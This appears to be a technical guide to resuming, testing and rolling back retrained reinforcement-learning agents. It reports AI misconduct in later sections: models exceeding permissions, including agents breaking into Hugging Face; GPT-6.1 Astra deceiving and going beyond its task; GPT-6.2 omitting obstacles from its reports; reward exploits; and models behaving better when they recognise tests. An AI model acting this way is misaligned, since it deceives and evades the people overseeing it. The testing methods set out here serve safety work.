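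The experiments trained agents with proximal policy optimization, which is not the setting the theorem covers. They used three simulated robots, with five runs each, and began pruning after the first quarter of training. At the best sparsity for each robot, magnitude pruning raised the average return under attack by 23 to 26 percent over an unpruned agent trained to resist attacks. Performance without an attack stayed the same or improved.

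The best sparsity is hard to predict from these results. The paper's text puts it at 30 to 50 percent for Walker2D, but its table gives 70 percent for magnitude pruning, even though the text says robustness has collapsed at that level. Some runs also did much worse than the average, which matters as much as the average itself to an engineer with only one agent to prune. With magnitude pruning on Walker2D, the worst of the five runs reached only 53 percent of the unpruned baseline under attack. The worst run was below the baseline in seven of the twelve combinations of pruning method and robot.

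## Resuming training after a change

An agent that performs as well after a change as before it can still lose its skills within the first few hundred updates of further training. The critic may no longer fit the policy or the reward, so it credits actions with gains they didn't cause. The optimiser's running averages are still based on the old network's gradients, and the replay buffer holds rewards computed by the old reward code. New random weights add noise, and Berner and colleagues warn that this noise makes an agent play badly and produces gradients large enough to destroy what it has learned. A function-preserving addition avoids the noise but leaves the other problems.

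### A restart sequence

1. Save the agent with its optimiser averages, replay buffer, component weights and code, so that a failed restart loses only the work done since.
2. Recalculate the stored rewards, and discard any data that the new reward code can't process.
3. Run the agent as usual, but set the learning rate, which scales every update, to zero. The optimiser's averages then adjust to the changed network while its weights stay the same.
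4. Train the critic alone until its predictions match the current policy's returns.
5. Raise the policy's learning rate to its normal value over many updates, and check whether performance falls.
6. Bring in the change itself gradually, if its nature allows this.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate projects, none of which tested the whole sequence. While the critic trains alone, the program should keep calculating the policy's gradients, even though the policy's learning rate is zero, so that the optimizer's running averages of those gradients can adjust as the critic improves.

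### Stored data with old rewards

Old rewards in the replay buffer can outweigh new ones for a long time. Suppose a correction raises the delivery robot's penalty for using the ramp from 1 to 6, and the buffer holds a million transitions. After 10,000 new steps, only 1 percent of the buffer has the new penalty. If the robot uses the ramp equally often in the old and new data, the critic learns an average penalty of $0.99\times1+0.01\times6=1.05$.

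If only the weight of one reward component has changed, from $w_i$ to $w_i'$, and the buffer stores each component's reward separately, the engineer can correct each stored total reward by adding $(w_i'-w_i)R_i$.

On-policy agents should discard old data. In an early version of OpenAI Five's training system, data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old by the time the optimiser received it. Berner and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were often useless or destructive.

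If the buffer starts empty, training keeps drawing the same few transitions until it fills. In small-scale tests of OpenAI Five, using each sample two or three times could halve learning speed, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. SAC tolerates much more reuse, but it also failed when Nikishin and colleagues trained it heavily on 100 transitions. The agent should therefore collect a reasonable amount of new data before its first update.

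### How Adam misjudges the step size

Adam updates its two running averages, $m$ for a parameter's gradient $g$ and $v$ for the gradient's square, as follows:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

It then moves the parameter by $\eta\,m/\sqrt v$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (This formula omits a tiny constant in the denominator and a correction for the start of a new run.) With the common settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, $m$ covers roughly the last 10 updates and $v$ the last 1,000. After a sudden change, $m$ therefore adjusts much faster than $v$.

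Suppose a parameter's gradient used to fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 0.01, so $m\approx0$ and $v=0.0001$. After a change to the agent, the gradient is a steady 1.

| Updates since the change | $m$ | $\sqrt v$ | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 3.0 η |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.110 | 6.5 η |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.309 | 3.2 η |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.795 | 1.3 η |

Once both averages have settled, a steady gradient produces a step of exactly $\eta$. The early steps, taken when the critic is least reliable, are up to 6.5 times too large.

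If the gradient instead shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the steps become too small and are still only $0.016\,\eta$ after 1,000 updates. Such small steps do no damage, but they can make a good repair appear ineffective.

Deleting Adam's running averages doesn't solve the problem, because a newly started Adam moves every parameter by $\eta$ on its first update, even if the gradient is pure noise. A settled optimiser's typical step on such a gradient is about $0.23\,\eta$. Adding new weights to an old optimiser can be worse. If the new weights' averages start at zero but the optimiser keeps its old step count, Adam's correction for averages that start at zero no longer applies, and the first step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}\approx3.2$ times $\eta$.

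Berner and colleagues avoided these errors by keeping the learning rate at zero for the first several hours after each change. OpenAI Five processed a batch about every two seconds, so three hours covers roughly 5,400 updates. At $\beta_2=0.999$, the old gradients then make up less than half a percent of $v$. The wait also let the mix of training games settle. A game could take two hours, so newly started games would at first supply data only from their opening minutes.

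OpenAI Five also limited each gradient to the range $\pm5\sqrt v$. In the example, this would cap the first step at half of $\eta$. But the limit rises with $v$, and after about 40 updates it no longer restricts a gradient of 1.

### Training the critic before the policy

Research on language models provides the clearest evidence that a bad critic can ruin a good policy. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length before answering and trained it further on mathematics problems. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

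The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, which is common practice. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give incomplete ones lower scores. The critic's estimates therefore rose along each response even when the reasoning made no progress. PPO reinforces each token, a word or part of a word, according to its advantage, which Yuan and colleagues calculated without discounting:

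$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\big(r_{t+l}+V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big).$$

If the estimate rises by 0.01 at every token and $\lambda=0.95$, a token far from the end receives a false advantage of $0.01/(1-0.95)=0.2$. Fewer of these false gains add up for tokens near the end, so training favoured early tokens. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias for the shorter responses.

One solution was to freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the critic on complete returns before updating the policy. After that, the responses no longer collapsed. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed this advance training from an improved version of the method, and the score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 60 to 11 percent. Their critic had needed only 50 steps of it.

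This is strong evidence for training the critic first, but the critics tested had never estimated any policy's value. A critic that was accurate for the old policy and is slightly wrong after a repair would probably do less damage.

It is less clear how long the critic should train. Yuan and colleagues compared 50, 100 and 150 steps, and the resulting models scored 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 percent on competition mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suspect the critic overfitted after 100 steps. But scores on science questions and programming hardly changed between 100 and 150 steps, so the evidence for an upper limit is weak. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They think the critic first learned the overall scale of the returns and only later which tokens mattered. Stopping when the fast fall ends would therefore be too early.

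Setting $\lambda=1$ for the policy makes a bad critic less dangerous, because the intermediate estimates cancel:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}r_{t+l}-V(s_t).$$

The remaining estimate doesn't depend on the next token, so its error adds noise to the policy gradient without changing the gradient's average direction. The noise is still a disadvantage, and in Yuan and colleagues' tests, a policy trained with $\lambda=1$ scored 29.4 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for $\lambda=0.99$. An engineer could use $\lambda=1$ for the first updates and then lower it, though they did not test this. GRPO has no critic, so a language model trained with it doesn't need this step.

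If the policy and critic share layers, freezing the policy leaves only the critic's own output layers to train. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. Their agent had learned to play the dungeon game NetHack by imitation and had no critic, so they trained the value output alone for 500 million game steps, which their system could process in less than a day.

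### Moving from stored data to live training

Robot agents can lose their skills in a similar way. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and then continue training live without it. Emptying an agent's replay buffer puts it in much the same position. On a simulated kitchen task, agents trained with two standard algorithms, CQL and IQL, fell to nearly zero success and never recovered. Agents trained with a third, CalQL, recovered but barely improved on their starting level.

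CQL and CalQL are designed to assign low values to unfamiliar actions, because recorded data can't correct an overestimate. Once the agent starts collecting its own data, it tries such actions, and the low values enter its training targets. If the next state is worth 10 but the critic estimates 2, then with $\gamma=0.99$ and no immediate reward the target is 1.98 instead of 9.9. The error spreads to earlier states, and the policy stops choosing actions that worked. By the time the estimates recovered, CQL's policy had lost its skills. An ordinary SAC critic isn't designed to underestimate unfamiliar actions in this way, so it may do better.

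The critic's error on new data stayed small throughout, while its error on old data grew. An engineer should therefore keep a fixed sample of old transitions and measure the error on those too.

Zhou and colleagues' WSRL lets the frozen policy act for 5,000 steps to fill the empty buffer, then trains the policy and critic together with a version of SAC. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly, and WSRL clearly beat most alternatives across seven simulated tasks. Without the 5,000 steps, it did worse or varied much more between runs. Filling the buffer with the same number of old transitions instead also worked less well. An engineer could also train the critic alone on the new data before unfreezing the policy, which would combine WSRL with the method used for language models.

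WSRL also worked on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. After learning from recorded data, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After another 11 minutes of collecting data with the frozen policy and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. An agent that started from random weights, with the same recorded data in its buffer, still failed every attempt after 50 minutes. The difference is large, but it comes from one task.

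In simulation, keeping the old critic sped up learning in mazes, where the recorded data covered many situations, but helped little on other tasks. If a repair has made the critic very inaccurate, starting a new one may therefore lose little.

### Phasing in the buyback action

Even with a well-trained critic, a new action can disrupt an agent's strategy. In Dota 2, buyback lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. A hand-written script originally made this decision for OpenAI Five, until Berner and colleagues tried letting the network make it in every game at once. At first the network used buyback worse than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback, and its overall skill fell significantly. The researchers thought the agent would probably recover, but that it might have to repeat a large amount of training first.

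They therefore gave the network control in a growing share of games, from 0 to 100 percent. If the agent's skill rating fell while they were phasing in a change this way, they reverted the change and tried again more slowly. They don't report how far skill fell or how long a successful phase-in took.

Gradually changing the weight of a reward component alters the reward in every episode, but introducing a new action in only some games at first leaves the other games unchanged, so the agent can keep practising its old strategy while it learns the new action.

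The team could sometimes switch to a new version of the game without phasing it in, because the old policy played well enough to adapt. Phasing in a change matters more when it adds a decision the network has never made before.

Changing the network's shape also meant converting the saved past opponents. In *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe using OpenAI Five's methods to keep their agent working while developers kept changing the shooting game it played.

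### Forgetting skills the agent doesn't practise

An agent can also forget skills during stable training if it doesn't reach the states where it needs them. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to remove a bolt from a wall and then push an object around a wall. They then added two stages before these, hammering in a nail and pushing another object. While the agent learned the new stages, it forgot the old ones. On the final stage, its success rate was zero after 100,000 steps, even though it still assigned high probabilities to some of the right actions. In the end it did no better than an agent trained from scratch.

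A small example from the paper shows how this happens. An agent starts in state A and can move to state B. It earns 1 for moving to B and 1 for each step it stays there, earns nothing for staying in A, and loses 1 for leaving B. One parameter $\theta$ controls both choices. The agent moves to B with probability $\theta$ and stays there with probability $2|\theta-0.5|$.

At $\theta=0$, the agent would stay in B forever but never goes there. Training raises $\theta$, so the agent reaches B more often but is more likely to leave it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of starting in A rises from 0 to 2.22 at $\theta=0.11$ and then falls, so gradient training stops there. The best policy, at $\theta=1$, is worth 10. If the agent had kept its perfect behaviour in B, the value would have risen all the way to 10. (The paper's text gives a different formula for this example, but the formula in its figure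 produces the reported value.)

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had practised only from the seventh room onward then had to start from the first room. It needed about 20 million steps to get back to the seventh room. By then it had become much worse at that room, and it never regained its earlier success rate there.

The NetHack agent is closer to a repaired agent, because it was a slightly flawed copy of a program that played well. It rarely left the first level, so its skills on deeper levels deteriorated while it trained. Pruning or resetting part of a working agent could have the same effect, since a small new error early in an episode can keep the agent from reaching later states. If the simulator can load saved states, the engineer can start some episodes from those later states.

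Language models can forget quickly too, as the answer-extracting model in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* did after its reward changed.

### Ways to preserve old skills

The simplest remedy is to keep old transitions in the replay buffer. Another is behavioural cloning, which stores a set of old states $\mathcal B$ and penalises the new policy $\pi_\theta$ for differing from the old policy $\pi_*$ in those states:

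$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big].$$

Kickstarting applies the same penalty, but in the states the agent currently visits. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalises changes to the weights, most heavily for the weights that most affect the old policy's outputs. Wołczyk and colleagues compared all four methods, applying the penalties to the policy but not to the critic.

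| Remedy | What the engineer has to keep | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Old transitions | The data | Works only for off-policy agents and can slow later learning |
| Cloning | Old states and the old policy's actions there | Needs more computing at every step |
| Kickstarting | The old network | Doesn't protect skills in states the agent no longer reaches |
| EWC | The old weights and their importance | Usually preserved less skill in these tests |
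| Frozen layers | Nothing extra | The frozen layers can't learn new features |

With cloning, the robot arm completed all four stages in 80 percent of episodes. In NetHack, kickstarting worked best and raised the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points, while ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse. Kickstarting failed completely on the robot arm and in Montezuma's Revenge because it also made the agent copy the old policy in early states that the old policy had never learned to handle. Even in NetHack, kickstarting struggled to preserve the agent's ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. Cloning preserved that ability because its stored games included the puzzle.

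Old data can also slow an agent's learning. Zhou and colleagues found that agents which kept training on their recorded data learned more slowly than agents that started from scratch with the same data in their buffers. The recorded data helped mainly at the start of live training, so an engineer could use it then and phase it out later.

Freezing layers protects only those layers, so further training can still overwrite what the layers above them learned. Wołczyk and colleagues froze the NetHack agent's input encoders for stability but still needed another method to preserve its skills.

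For a repair, the most serious drawback is that a penalty for leaving the old policy also protects the fault. Suppose the old policy makes a faulty choice 90 percent of the time, and the corrected reward makes that choice worth 1 less than the alternative. If training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the cloning penalty, the probability $p$ of the faulty choice settles where

$$\frac{0.9}{p}-\frac{0.1}{1-p}=\frac1\beta.$$

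The agent still makes the faulty choice 68 percent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 9 percent of the time at $\beta=0.1$, but the lower value also protects its good habits less. Wołczyk and colleagues likewise warn that these methods can stop an agent from improving if its old policy is poor. With kickstarting in NetHack, they multiplied the penalty's weight by 0.99998 each training step, which halves it about every 35,000 steps.

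For a repair, it is better to apply the penalty only where the old behaviour was right. Zhai and colleagues did something similar when their agent's basic skills deteriorated after they added an input for goals. They penalised differences from the old policy only when the goal was empty, and kept 20 percent of the data-collecting machines working on the original task. With cloning, an engineer can leave the faulty states out of the stored set. This requires knowing where the fault occurs, and if the fault affects most of what the agent does, there are few states left to protect.

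## Testing the changed agent, and choosing between keeping it, rolling back and restarting

Once the new training has settled, the engineer must choose between the saved agent and the changed one. The changed agent should have lost the fault and kept its old skills. Rare dangerous behaviour should be no more common than before, and the agent should not have found a new way to earn reward without doing the task. Its average return can rise even if it fails all four checks.

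Suppose an engineer retrains a delivery robot because it does badly when its loading bay is crowded. Over many test runs, the two versions compare like this:

| Kind of run | Share of runs | Old average return | New average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 50 | 52 |
| Crowded loading bay | 3% | 20 | 20 |
| Delivery by lift | 1% | 50 | 10 |

A serious collision reduces a run's reward by another 200, and these collisions rise from 1 to 3 in every 1,000 runs. The overall average still rises from 48.9 to 50.0, even though the robot is no better in a crowded bay and has largely forgotten how to use the lift. The gain on ordinary runs comes from an exploit in which the robot takes some parcels back and delivers them a second time. Ordinary runs are so common that this small gain outweighs everything else.

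The engineer should report results separately for each situation and count dangerous failures instead of averaging them into the return. To detect whether the agent is exploiting the reward, the engineer needs a measure that is not part of the reward, such as the number of parcels customers received for a delivery agent.

Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five on a reward that included gathering resources and characters' deaths, but judged it by the games it won against a fixed pool of reference agents. They used these results to calculate a rating called TrueSkill. Random play has a rating of 0, and an agent with a lead of about 8.3 points wins roughly 80 percent of games. The pool has to stay fixed because an agent that plays against its own latest version wins about half its games however much it improves.

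An agent with a high rating, or even a win over the world champions, may still lose to some unusual strategy. OpenAI looked for one by letting the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The agent won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned. It lost 42 of the other 4,117, or about 1 percent. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, so some teams won more than once. A team that wins repeatedly may have found a reliable weakness, which would not show up in the overall win rate.

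### When old test results still apply

Safety tests on the old version don't automatically cover the new one. They do after a function-preserving change, but only until training resumes.

For a very small change, the engineer can limit how much the failure rate may have risen. The engineer takes recorded runs of the old version, gives the new version the same observations, and checks at every step whether it would have chosen the same action. If it agrees throughout a run, it would have had the same outcome. The failure rates $f$ therefore satisfy

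$$f_{\text{new}}\le f_{\text{old}}+d,$$

where $d$ is the share of runs with at least one disagreement. This assumes that the task is unchanged and, for agents that choose at random, that both versions use the same random numbers.

The bound on the changed agent's failure rate soon becomes too loose to use as the two versions disagree more often. If a run has 200 decisions and the versions disagree on one decision in 10,000, up to 2 percent of runs contain a disagreement. If the old failure rate was below 1 percent, the new rate is then guaranteed only to be below 3 percent. At one disagreement in 1,000 decisions, that limit rises to 21 percent. Most disagreements are probably harmless, but the engineer needs new tests to find out.

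A language model is even less likely to pass such a check, because one changed word alters everything it writes afterwards. Training can also affect behaviour far from its target, as when OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality led the model to mention goblins in other responses too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the commentator thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives a later example. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion model performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but OpenAI observed that resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, had worsened. It then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. OpenAI would have missed the problem if it had relied on the earlier model's jailbreak results.

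### How many episodes a test needs

If every episode independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The limit is 14 percent after 20 episodes without a failure, about 1 percent after 300, and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. A single failure in 300 episodes raises the limit from 1.0 to 1.6 percent.

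A rule that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable agents. An agent that fails in 0.5 percent of episodes has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. An engineer who would accept that agent should plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

The episodes must also be independent. Suppose the engineer runs the robot 30 times in each of ten building layouts, and the layout alone determines whether it fails. The 300 runs then contain only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

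Comparing two versions takes many more episodes than testing one. To distinguish failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test to 5 percent when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Episodes per version |
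|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

With only 300 episodes per version, a test would detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent less than one time in five, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the change was safe.

### Using the same starting states

The engineer can save many episodes by running both versions from the same starting states and comparing the results pair by pair. Some starts are harder than others, and pairing stops this variation from obscuring the difference between the agents. If returns have standard deviation $\sigma$ for both versions and correlation $\rho$ within pairs, the variance of the difference is

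$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

For example, detecting a change of 1 in the average return when $\sigma=10$ takes about 1,570 episodes per version without pairing, or about 314 pairs if the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8.

Pairing can help with rare failures too. Suppose the old version fails from 1 percent of starts, and the new one fails from the same starts plus another 1 percent. Only pairs in which one version fails and the other succeeds provide evidence of a difference. Six such pairs, all with the new version failing, are enough for a significant result, because if the versions were equally good, the same version would fail in all six only 3 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of collecting six takes about 790 pairs, compared with 2,300 separate episodes per version.

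The saving is smaller if the two versions fail from different starts. It is also smaller in long, random tasks, because the runs diverge after the first different action. In a simulator, the engineer can keep the runs more similar by using the same random numbers in both for events such as the arrival of other robots.

### Known hard situations

Ordinary test runs may miss rare but dangerous situations. If a child runs in front of the robot once in 1,000 runs, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 ordinary runs won't include it. The engineer can instead start 300 simulated runs just before that moment. If the robot avoids a collision every time, its collision rate there is at most about 1 percent, so this situation causes a collision in at most about one ordinary run in 100,000. It would take about 300,000 ordinary runs without a collision to show the same thing.

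This calculation assumes that the changed robot meets children as rarely as the old one did. If the changed robot passes a school more often, its collision rate can rise even though it reacts to children just as well. The engineer has to measure both how often each situation occurs and how the agent handles it.

The list of hard situations should include past failures, the states that exposed the original fault, and the rare states, found during the diagnosis, in which a reward component or an input mattered most. It should also include situations that require skills the agent seldom uses, because it may have forgotten them during the new training. Some situations should stay out of training, because the agent may otherwise memorize responses to them without learning to handle similar ones.

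OpenAI built such a test from a real incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Twenty trials per model would be enough to show that the two differ, but twenty trials without a failure would still allow a failure rate of up to 14 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

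A test based on one incident also covers only behaviour similar to that incident. To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI repeats attacks from earlier test periods and uses automated attackers to search for new ones.

A language model, unlike most robots, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A lower failure rate in a newer model can therefore come partly from better recognition of tests. Tests that closely resemble real use reduce the problem but may not remove it.

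### Setting rollback limits in advance

The engineer should decide before testing which results will lead to a rollback. After weeks of work on a repair, the engineer may be tempted to explain away a bad result or to keep testing until a good one appears. Checking the data five times during a test and stopping at the first significant difference raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to about 14 percent. The engineer should therefore also fix the number of episodes in advance, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. A severe failure can still end the test early.

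A limit should apply to the worst plausible result, not just the measured one. Suppose the engineer will accept a loss of up to 2 in the average return on old tasks. If the measured loss is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.6, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound is $0.5+1.645\times0.6\approx1.5$, so the agent passes. With a standard error of 1.2, the bound is about 2.5, and the measurements are too imprecise to show either that the agent is worse or that it is good enough.

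For the delivery robot, the limits could be:

- The average return in a crowded loading bay must reach at least 35.
- The average return on lift deliveries must fall by no more than 2.
- Serious collisions must not increase by more than 1 in 1,000 runs.
- Customers must receive at least 99 parcels for every 100 deliveries that earn a reward.

Testing the collision limit alone takes about 12,000 runs per version if the old collision rate is 1 in 1,000. That is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real robot. If the engineer can't run enough tests, the remaining options are to restrict where the robot may go, have a person supervise it, or keep it out of use.

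Testing many candidates also raises the chance that a flawed one passes by luck. An agent with a 1 percent failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the engineer tests 20 such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. This is a realistic concern, since Berner and colleagues made many unsuccessful attempts at changes. The engineer should retest any candidate that passes, using new starting states.

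Rollback also requires a saved version that still works in the current environment. OpenAI Five's team switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the world champions. An agent saved before such an update may need conversion or more training before it can play well. Rollback also won't remove dangerous behavior that the saved version already had.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

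In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

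OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which does not identify the evaluations. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes tests in which the model did not accurately disclose what it had done or went beyond its authorised task without checking back.

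A single score that combined persistence with honesty could have hidden this trade-off. A model that gives up less often may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask, though the reports don't show that one change caused the other. OpenAI found this problem before release, so it could withhold the update, whereas it had to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o after people were already using it.

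OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Some reporting problems remained. The system card passages that thezvi quotes describe GPT-6.2 as more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

The news reports explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, but not how the company changed its training afterwards. The case therefore supports testing each version separately before release, but it doesn't show whether further training repaired GPT-6.1 or whether a fresh run would have been better.

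### OpenAI Five against a fresh run

The best direct comparison between repeatedly changing an agent and restarting comes from OpenAI Five. After the match against the world champions, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game, network and training code from the beginning.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, in PFlops/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
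| Major changes during training | Over 20 | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

One PFlops/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Rerun became much better than OpenAI Five with about a fifth as much computing. It was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off.

Even so, restarting after every change would not necessarily have been better. Twenty runs like Rerun would have used about 3,000 PFlops/s-days of compute, nearly four times as much as OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues estimate that these runs would have taken 40 months instead of 10, but they call the comparison naive because they would have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart. The estimate also assumes that every restart would have continued to full skill. Five restarts would have used about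 as much compute as the long run, so a team that could test most of its ideas in small experiments might have done better by restarting a few times.

The 40-month estimate is also uncertain. The paper states that Rerun took two months, but the dates it gives, May 18 to June 12, 2019, span less than four weeks. At that length, twenty runs would take about 16 months. The discrepancy doesn't affect the computing figures.

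Rerun also benefited from what the team had learned during the long run, and its design didn't exist when OpenAI Five's training began in June 2018. By changing the agent in place, the team also always had a skilled player to test new ideas on, and could move to a new version of the game just before an important match.

OpenAI Five leveled off below Rerun, possibly because changes to its network had damaged its ability to learn, or because early training in older versions of the game had left habits that were hard to lose. It also still had some deprecated observations, and its learning rate and discount factor had changed differently from Rerun's during training. There was only one run of each kind, so the comparison can't separate these explanations from one another or from chance.

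The comparison also doesn't show what happens after a single repair, because most of OpenAI Five's changes were additions, not repairs of a faulty part. Rerun's 98 percent win rate against OpenAI Five doesn't prove that it was equally strong against people, whose strategies can be quite different. The comparison supports restarting once the design has settled and the team can afford a new run. Berner and colleagues see little need for their method when a team understands the environment from the start.

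### Starting a new agent from an old one

An engineer who wants a new design can still use some of what the old agent learned. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) start a new agent from an old one's policy and data. The new agent (the student) can differ from the old one (the teacher) in both architecture and learning algorithm.

The difficulty is that their student has to learn Q-values, while the teacher provides only a policy. Their method, QDagger, trains the student's Q-function on rewards and at the same time rewards it for agreeing with the teacher:

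$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{TD}}-\lambda_t\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_T(a|s)\,\log\pi(a|s)\Big],\qquad \pi(a|s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{TD}}$ is the usual loss for fitting Q-values to rewards, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy, and $\pi$ is a policy calculated from the student's Q-values. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly $\pi$ prefers actions with higher values. The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda_t$, which would push the student away from the teacher, so the loss needs the minus sign shown here.

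Training has three stages:

1. Train the student on the teacher's stored data with the full loss.
2. Let the student act, and train it with the same loss on its own data.
3. Reduce $\lambda_t$ to zero, so that the student learns only from rewards and can become better than the teacher.

The last stage can make the student worse. Suppose the teacher chooses one of two actions 90 percent of the time, and $\tau=1$. The imitation term pushes the difference between the student's two Q-values toward $\ln 9\approx2.2$, even if the true difference in future reward is only 0.5. When the imitation term fades, the student has to correct these values, and it may play worse until it does. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this kind of inconsistency caused the sharp drops in performance they saw with some other methods.

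"Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning" compared six methods on ten Atari games, with three runs per game. The teacher was a DQN agent trained for 400 million frames, which took seven days per run. The student was another DQN agent that trained on 10 million frames of its own and stopped using the teacher after the first 6 million. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, an agent trained from scratch reached about 0.39.

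Only QDagger surpassed the teacher overall, doing so in 75 percent of the runs. Adding the teacher's old data to the student's replay buffer helped only slightly. Pretraining the student on that data recovered about half of the teacher's performance. Kickstarting, which skips pretraining, got worse when the teacher's influence ended. The drop was severe when the targets used only one step of actual reward, but performance recovered quickly with three steps.

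The researchers also tested larger changes of design and other tasks:

| Task | Old agent trained further | New design from scratch | New design with QDagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Soon stopped improving much | Overtook the old agent within 25 million frames | Overtook the old agent within 5 million frames |
| Running humanoid | Eventually got worse | Reached the same final level as QDagger | Learned faster for the first 10 million steps |
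| Balloon navigation | Best result | Did worse than the original agent | One design matched the original agent, and another beat it |

On Atari, the new design would have needed another 50 million frames, or 48 hours on one graphics processor, to catch up without the old agent's help. On the humanoid task, QDagger saved 10 to 12 hours but didn't improve the final result.

The balloon agents had to move up or down to reach favourable winds. The original agent had trained for 40 days in a more detailed simulator and over a wider region than the new agents did. This experience probably explains why training its own network further worked best. Passing on its policy without its weights or its original data lost some of that experience. These results come from only two runs per agent.

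Changing the training settings is sometimes enough to improve a stalled agent, and is worth trying before replacing it. Agarwal and colleagues continued training an older DQN agent that had almost stopped improving. It made no progress with the same learning rate, but with a lower one its score rose by 50 percent after 1 million more frames. They then switched its optimiser to Adam and used three-step targets. After 20 million frames, it matched an agent trained from scratch with Adam for 400 million.

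In a repair, unlike in these experiments, the teacher has a known fault. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the student can inherit a teacher's undesirable traits. They also found that two teachers with similar scores produced students with different results, so a teacher's score alone doesn't show whether it is suitable. As with behavioural cloning, the imitation term can exclude states where the teacher is known to fail, though the researchers did not test this.

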